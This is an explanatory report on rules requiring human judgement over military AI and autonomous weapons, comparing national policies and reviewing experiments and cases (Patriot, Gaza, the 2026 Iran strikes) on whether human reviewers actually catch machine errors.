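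The directive does not cover some technologies, including mines, unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Horowitz said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including most decision-support software. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee sought to close part of that gap with a version of the annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and argues that the software running the sequence from detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system.

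Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reported that officials had said little about which weapons had gone through the review process. The defence act passed that month requires regular reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, which helps legislators more than the public.

### Whether the 2023 directive still stands

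In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and required a review every year after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending on 24 July. It is not clear from the public record whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the last version that can be confirmed.

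The memorandum does not repeal the rule on human judgement, but it calls for an update that respects the chain of command and fits a policy of adopting AI faster. Although the government resisted the term "human control" in Geneva, the memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Controllability in this sense is a property of the machine, and the definition does not specify who must exercise this ability or before which decisions.

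Congress may put parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into statute. The draft is more specific than the directive about what judgment requires. Systems would need fail-safes that allow manual control and a way for people to intervene in or terminate an operation. They would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which is close to the traceability that states removed from the Geneva text. The department would log failures and near misses in a central repository. At the same time, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

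A statute would matter because the department can rewrite or waive its own directive, but only Congress can change a law. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a text negotiated from the House and Senate versions. It was still a bill then, so it did not bind American forces, and the committee drafts are evidence only of what legislators wanted.

### China's two categories

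China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, it gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
- Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
- The weapon kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
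- It learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities beyond what people expected.

The paper does not explicitly say that a weapon must meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, but they make little sense as alternatives. If one were enough, any rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal. The conditions are usually read cumulatively, and together they describe a very small class of weapons.

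A drone that hunts people in a city for six hours, attacks whoever matches its target profile and cannot be recalled would meet the prohibition's conditions on lethality, autonomy and termination. It would still fall outside the prohibition, because it looks for a match rather than killing regardless of target and, if its software stays fixed during the mission, it does not evolve. A manufacturer could take a more dangerous weapon out of the category just by adding a stop command. A weapon that did kill regardless of target would already be unlawful under the rule of distinction, so the ban would forbid little that the law now permits.

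Weapons that China classes as acceptable can be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). On paper, the suspension requirement is stricter than the American directive. The imaginary drone doesn't meet it, so the drone is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. Many of the weapons that worry other governments also fit neither category.

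China has said it could support a legally binding instrument when conditions are ripe. In 2026 it joined the Geneva consensus on a broad characterisation of autonomous weapons, which can include systems that do not kill indiscriminately or learn. Accepting that characterisation does not commit China to a ban. China has no known public counterpart to US Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot check what its commanders are required to do.

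### Russia, Britain and Austria

Russia argues in the Geneva talks that each state should choose its own forms of human control. A paper it submitted in March 2023, on its armed forces' concept for weapons that use AI, lists several ways to exercise that control: making the system more reliable, limiting its targets, restricting the time, place and scale of its use, or having an operator intervene and deactivate it.

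Russia's list overlaps with the measures that SIPRI and the ICRC recommend, but the freedom to choose from it is a problem. If better reliability alone can count as human control, a state could satisfy the principle before a weapon is deployed, and no commander would need to consider an attack. The American phrase "appropriate levels" leaves about as much room for interpretation. Unlike Russia, however, the United States has published the questions its reviewers must answer, which gives critics a standard to hold it to.

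British policy changed in 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle, and considers that such weapons could not comply with IHL. Under the policy, people can be involved by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting limits in advance. The policy is clearer than the promise that Article 36 criticised in 2013, but it does not specify whether a person must consider each attack.

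JSP 936, a ministry directive from November 2024, turns the policy into duties for officials. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. In June 2025 the government's Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The directive's rules will be harder to apply to such a network, because much of the human involvement in it will consist of people responding to what software shows them.

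Austria describes the human role in similar terms to Britain but draws a different legal conclusion. Britain has argued since 2013 that existing law is enough, while Austria wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulate the others. Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024 to build support for negotiations and has led resolutions on the subject at the UN General Assembly. Its policy mainly proposes rules for all states and includes much less on how Austrian officers should supervise a weapon. A treaty would also restrict Austria less than a state that plans to build such weapons in large numbers, so it is easier for Austria to support one.

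### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also made joint commitments outside the UN. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

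Much of the declaration restates Directive 3000.09 in looser terms. Endorsing states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and be able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways. They should also train the people who use or approve AI well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is broader in scope than the directive because it applies to all military AI, so it also covers an officer's approval of a target recommended by AI. However, it is not legally binding and sets no minimum level of human involvement in any attack.

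The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced a separate series of texts. The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. The *Blueprint for Action* from the Seoul summit in September 2024 was more concrete. It called for states to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 states supported it, including the United States but not China.

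The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the summit's 20 principles, which affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed them, but the United States and China declined. Countries can endorse a text after a summit, so the fall from 60 endorsements to 35 may overstate the loss of support, though the absence of both leading military AI powers is harder to discount.

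### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China disagree about much else, but both support one narrow requirement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both states gave up little by making this commitment, because launch decisions are extremely rare and no leader is likely to want a machine to make one.

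The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further by pledging human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The difference could be decisive because, if faulty software reported an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would have full control of the launch and might still start a war by mistake. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov helped by doubting such a warning, long before anyone reached a decision to launch.

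The Lima statement has not become a treaty, and it contains no definitions or means of verification. Russia has made no matching public commitment. At the end of 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia both voted against it.

US rules on AI in nuclear decisions have become less clear. Under the defence act passed in December 2024, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A framework from October 2024 also forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to those decisions. That ban has probably lapsed, because the framework accompanied National Security Memorandum-25, which the White House rescinded in June 2026 together with "associated guidance". The new memorandum does not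 mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. These changes do not show that anyone plans to automate a launch. The Senate committee's draft would restore a firm rule by prohibiting the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

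### The policies compared

| Policy | Wording on the human role | Scope | Legal force | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023; update ordered in 2026) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding within the department, which can change it | Four exemptions from senior review; waiver for urgent need; no cyber or non-weapon systems |
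| China's working paper (2022) | Acceptable weapons are always under human control and people can suspend them | Autonomous weapons | Diplomatic position | Prohibition covers only weapons with all five characteristics, on the usual reading |
| Russia's concept paper (2023) | Human control, in forms each state chooses | Weapons that use AI | National concept and diplomatic position | No required form of control |
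| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | "Meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons; JSP 936 covers military AI generally | Binding within the ministry | Limits set in advance can be enough |
| Austria's position | Meaningful human control | Autonomous weapons | Proposal for a treaty | Details left to negotiation |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Trained people make "context-informed judgments" | All military AI | Political commitment | No minimum human role in an attack |
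| REAIM text, A Coruña (2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Military AI | Political commitment | United States and China did not endorse it |
| US-China statement (2024) | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear launch decisions | Political commitment | Does not cover warning, targeting or communications |

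## Whether operators exercise the control that rules assume

Every policy that relies on human judgement assumes that someone will notice when a machine is wrong and act on it. Researchers have tested this assumption on students, the general public, cadets and serving soldiers. People deferred to worthless advice in some experiments and ignored advice that could have helped them in others.

### How control becomes nominal

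Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss something, such as a school next to a barracks, because the machine did not flag it. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error.

Operators may also reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as an airliner. But the display was confusing, so the crew may not have understood the system's conclusion. Either way, the officers had all the formal control that a rule could give them.

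Control can also weaken when operators lose skills. Analysts learn to interpret footage by doing it, so a reviewer who has spent two years approving a program's interpretations may still have the authority to overrule it but no longer know when to. Lack of time and information has a similar effect. An officer who has twenty seconds to decide and sees only a coordinate and a confidence score has formal authority but cannot check the recommendation.

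Tiredness can also affect how operators exercise control. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that software that pointed out possible targets did not improve performance even when participants were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer may therefore be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

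### Two earlier experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing, but made the suggestions right or wrong at random.

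Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice contradicted them about half the time, so if they seldom switched when it agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of all disagreements. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on advice but not how often the advice misled them.

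Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the damage more directly. They reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which group it showed. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

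In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67 per cent. In those cases their accuracy fell from an initial 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online. They deferred even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible, and those who thought it more intelligent deferred more.

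The participants were not a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real targeting procedures. More importantly, participants could not look at the symbol again once it had gone. They had only a shaky memory of it and the robot's assessment, so it was fairly reasonable to defer to a partner that seemed competent. The experiments are good evidence about reviewers who cannot check a recommendation independently, but weaker evidence about those who have live video and time to watch it.

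### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check each aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group.

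Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it because the cadets volunteered and took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in the experiment the "tested" advice was no more accurate. The cadets' good calibration would therefore be of little use in an army that exaggerated how well it had tested its software.

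Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure needs caution because the calculation for the public uses 1,592 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed an already correct answer, leaving nothing to change.

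*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian study, offers stronger evidence that people ignore a machine. In it, 81 trainee officers watched short videos of a stranger approaching soldiers they were supposed to protect, and chose whether to shoot. Some videos carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on decisions, even when the footage was blurred. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

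This is only partly reassuring. In one set of clear videos, trainees had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but a 32 per cent chance when the person held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two in three trainees would have shot the person with the camera, and correct labels made no measurable difference. Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

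The largest military sample comes from two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting (summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially clear when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

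The result challenges the assumption that soldiers automatically trust machines. But comparing approval rates shows only whether people trust colleagues or software more. It does not measure how many mistakes they catch. An officer who approved 95 per cent of colleagues' recommendations and 85 per cent of the software's would count as averse to the algorithm but could still approve most of its errors. Extra information that leads people to approve more strikes is an improvement only if those strikes are justified.

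Soldiers may also trust a machine's data more than its ethical advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice.

### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

Medicine provides striking evidence that professionals defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Although the radiologists could see the image throughout, when the suggestion was wrong the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

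The radiologists saw a run of correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas the Australian trainees encountered errors at random. This difference could explain much of the contrast, although the tasks differed in other ways. It fits an older finding, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more errors from automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

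As a targeting system improves, it makes fewer errors, but reviewers may become less likely to catch those that remain, which is a problem for any rule that relies on human review. A realistic test would therefore insert a few wrong recommendations after a long series of correct ones and count how many the reviewers reject. It would also have to run for weeks or months, because an experiment lasting 12 or 20 minutes cannot reveal a loss of skill.

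### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Such errors occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American units using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units in that phase of the war, nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft.

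The Washington research institute CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an error in an automated decision aid started the sequence, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

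The crews' reliance on the Patriot had causes beyond inattention. A crew that hesitates over a real ballistic missile may die with the people it is protecting, the nine successful engagements gave crews good reason to trust the system, and the Army itself had made reliance on automation normal. A rule requiring people to supervise the Patriot would have changed little, because people were already supervising it. John Hawley, whose training advice appears above, later wrote about the system in *Patriot Wars* (2017), after more than 35 years of work on Army air defences.

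### When a person formally decides

Rules on autonomous weapons apply to at least some uses of the Patriot missile system, but mostly not to decision-support systems. The general law of war, including the duty to verify targets, does apply to them. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that discussion of this duty has focused on operators, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons to the risks of decision-support systems.

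David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from detection to attack, and AI that controls it. The distinction is useful, but it depends on what reviewers actually do, which outsiders can rarely observe.

Keeping a check independent is also difficult when one platform performs many tasks. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, Maven's tools can identify and track people and objects, compare courses of action, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. If an officer checks a recommended target against a damage estimate from the same platform, an error in the underlying data may affect both.

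### What is known about Gaza

Israel has used software to help find targets in Gaza, and people formally approve the strikes. Neither fact is seriously disputed, but there is disagreement over how much those people check. The Belgian peace research group GRIP (2025) writes that a system called Lavender helped to produce data listing 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target and that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If the total and the error rate are both right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

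The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

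Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal expert who has taken part in deliberations on targets, told SIGNAL Media that the Gospel system should count as a "means of warfare", even though commanders may disregard its recommendations. If other governments accepted that classification, they would have a stronger reason to put similar software through legal review.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept. This would clear individual reviewers of automation bias, but it would not make their approvals more meaningful, because a reviewer can follow the procedure exactly and still approve many wrong targets if commanders accept weak evidence.

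The conflicting accounts may each be accurate for different units. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. Outsiders could settle the matter only with records of how long reviews took, what evidence reviewers opened and how often they rejected a target.

### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from Maven. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 American strikes and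 says that Maven supported almost all of them.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of them months earlier. Staffing is a better reason for concern. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely worked as programmed, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

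The most serious known error occurred on the first day, when missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

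The role of AI is still disputed. EconoTimes and Erfan both rely on a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline therefore overstates AI's role by blaming it alone. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that AI was probably not the source of the failure, because the data was out of date and people had validated the strike with satellite images.

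These explanations can be compatible, because a person who checks a target against an old image may repeat the software's mistake, especially if the person and the software depend on the same intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not mean anyone had checked whether the building was a school.

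President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike, according to Erfan. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. It added that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An automated check could flag an old image more consistently than a tired analyst, but it would need newer or different data to show what had changed on the ground.

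Supporters of AI targeting hope that it will reduce civilian harm overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence of such a reduction, reporting instead that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced. The timing does not prove that the software caused the rise, because the pace and aims of the campaign may also have changed.

### A worked example: 96 seconds for each target

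The following example is invented. A program recommends 600 targets a day, and two people review them in eight-hour shifts without breaks. The time for each recommendation is:

*2 reviewers × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 600 = 96 seconds*

Suppose a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing all 600 recommendations would then take 150 hours, or about 19 shifts. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, that reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors in 96-second reviews and 80 per cent in 15-minute reviews, and that they approve every correct recommendation. The army could also keep two reviewers and limit the program to the 64 recommendations they can review properly.

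| Arrangement | Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, no limit | 600 | 96 seconds | 60 | 42 |
| About 19 reviewers, no limit | 600 | 15 minutes | 60 | 12 |
| Two reviewers, with a limit | 64 | 15 minutes | 6.4 | About 1.3 |

In all three cases, a person approves every target. More reviewers would prevent 30 of the 42 mistaken approvals each day, leaving 12 a day, or 84 a week. The limit prevents many more, but it means ignoring most of the program's correct recommendations.

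The catch rates are assumptions, and an army would have to measure its own. Extra time helps only if reviewers have something useful to examine, so fifteen minutes with the same outdated photograph might be no better than 96 seconds.

Shereshevsky gives a reason to accept the limit, though commanders would probably consider it an unacceptable waste of valid targets. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the AI system could lead to far more destruction without any formal breach of the law.

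Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany therefore consider stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use decision-support software. States could presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software.

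### Can a rule on oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies, mostly on civilian matters, and finds that people generally cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies therefore give agencies and the public a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

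Green's criticism is stronger when applied to military targeting. Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an algorithm may be able to appeal, but a person killed in an air strike cannot. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to cite a human decision without showing what it involved.

The main reply is that oversight can be improved. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2025) recommends practical guidance and training to help people assess a program's output critically. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but do not prove one. More staff and limits on volume can give reviewers more time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. These measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but researchers still need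 to test them on decisions about force.

Better interfaces can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant that provides citations to help people check court cases in which the defendant has not responded. It improved reviewers' accuracy by 6 per cent and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25 per cent. These gains may not carry over to military decisions, where the situation can change during the review and an adversary may use camouflage.

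Green could accept all these results, because they come from tests of particular forms of oversight. He objects to policies that assume without evidence that oversight helps. An army could meet much of this objection by setting a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, testing them with hidden errors at the speed expected in war, and reducing the number of recommendations they review if they fail. Secrecy would still limit the public review he wants.

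Such a test would also have to reflect how commanders use the time that software saves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which AI handles technical details so that people have more time for larger questions, such as compliance with the law of war. Commanders can also use that time to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

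## How law separates military use from civilian AI development

Software that finds military trucks in drone footage may differ only slightly from software that counts trucks for a city's traffic department, so a law that restricts the software itself affects both the army and the city. Lawmakers can instead restrict only how the army uses the software. This does not restrict the developer, but the army may then receive a product that nobody designed for soldiers to control.

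### Three choices

States can regulate military use and leave civilian AI to ordinary law, regulate civilian AI and exempt defence, or restrict AI development in general because of its military potential.

The United States is closest to the first choice. Directive 3000.09 sets detailed rules for autonomous weapons, but the country has no general federal law on civilian AI. The European Union and South Korea made the second choice. So did the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, in its 2024 convention on AI.

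No major power has adopted the third choice as a general rule for its own developers. The early history of nuclear energy shows what such a rule could involve. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned the country's fissile material and treated data on atomic energy as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Such a monopoly would be much harder to impose on AI, which thousands of firms and universities already develop.

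Milder versions of the third choice exist. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow military AI in China, but they also slow civilian developers there. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, according to its recitals, include helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This duty exists because people might misuse a civilian model, but it requires tests and safeguards and does not forbid anyone to build the model.

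A state can exempt defence from its civilian AI law and still support international efforts to govern military AI, because the two cover different activities. South Korea exempts defence from its civilian AI law but co-founded the REAIM summits and endorsed their principles on military AI. EU members apply the AI Act at home and joined the consensus in Geneva on autonomous weapons. China also separates civilian and military rules. Its rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, and its Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission.

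A state with both a civilian AI law and military AI rules can still leave a gap if the civilian law exempts more than the military rules cover. The main example is software that recommends targets to an officer. The AI Act does not apply when an army uses such software, and the elements agreed in Geneva mostly do not either. The general law of war still applies, as does any policy the army's own government has adopted.

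### Defence exclusions in civilian AI laws

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not the user has modified the system, and it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because it depends on purpose, the Act can apply to some customers' use of a program but not others'.

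Recital 24 explains that the Act excludes military uses because member states remain responsible for their own national security and because public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. If a company offers one product for both military and civilian purposes, it must comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the army's own use of the product.

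EU legislators reasonably left military AI to international law, since international humanitarian law already applied to every attack. But that law does not specify how much human involvement an attack needs, and the Geneva elements that address the question are not binding.

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes matters of national defence, as the organisation's founding statute of 1949 does. Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. The convention therefore sets conditions on an intelligence agency's use of AI but not on an army's. Armies remain bound by the human rights treaties that already apply to them.

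South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, if it belongs to a category specified by presidential decree. Read literally, this exemption is narrower than the EU's. The EU AI Act does not cover an army's own use of a civilian product it buys, whereas in South Korea a product with civilian customers is not "solely" for defence and so would not qualify. The practical difference may be small, because most of the Korean duties fall on businesses that develop or supply AI.

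These exclusions also exempt military AI from some of the most specific rules on human oversight that any legislature has passed. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must let the people who oversee it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can relax this requirement for police and border authorities. South Korea also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen loan or job applicants.

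The European rule on biometric matches is stricter about how many people must confirm a decision than anything states have agreed for air strikes. Campaigners have noticed the contrast, and UNODA's programme for the September 2026 session in Geneva included an event comparing the European and Korean laws to see how the talks could put human judgement and control into practice. Not all of the civilian rules would transfer to military use. A second independent check is feasible for a planned strike on a named person, but not for an incoming missile when a ship has only seconds to respond. Green's doubt that people can perform the oversight expected of them also applies to civilian rules.

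### An image-recognition model that changes hands

In this invented example, a European company trains a model to recognise vehicles in aerial images. The table shows how the rules change as the model passes from one user to another.

| Stage | EU AI Act | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company develops the model in its laboratory | Mostly does not apply before sale | Data protection law, if the images identify people |
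| A city buys it to count traffic | Applies, with few duties for a use that is not high-risk | Ordinary contract and liability law |
| An army uses it unchanged to sort drone footage | Does not apply to this use | IHL and national military policy |
| A contractor retrains it and installs it in a loitering munition | Does not apply | IHL, legal review, national weapons policy, the non-binding Geneva elements |
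| A fire service uses the retrained model to find vehicles in smoke | Applies again | Ordinary contract and liability law |

The army uses the same software as the city. The company tested it on city streets in ordinary weather, which made sense for counting traffic, and the AI Act gives the company no reason to test it against camouflage or decoys. The army therefore has to find out for itself how the software performs against an enemy who hides.

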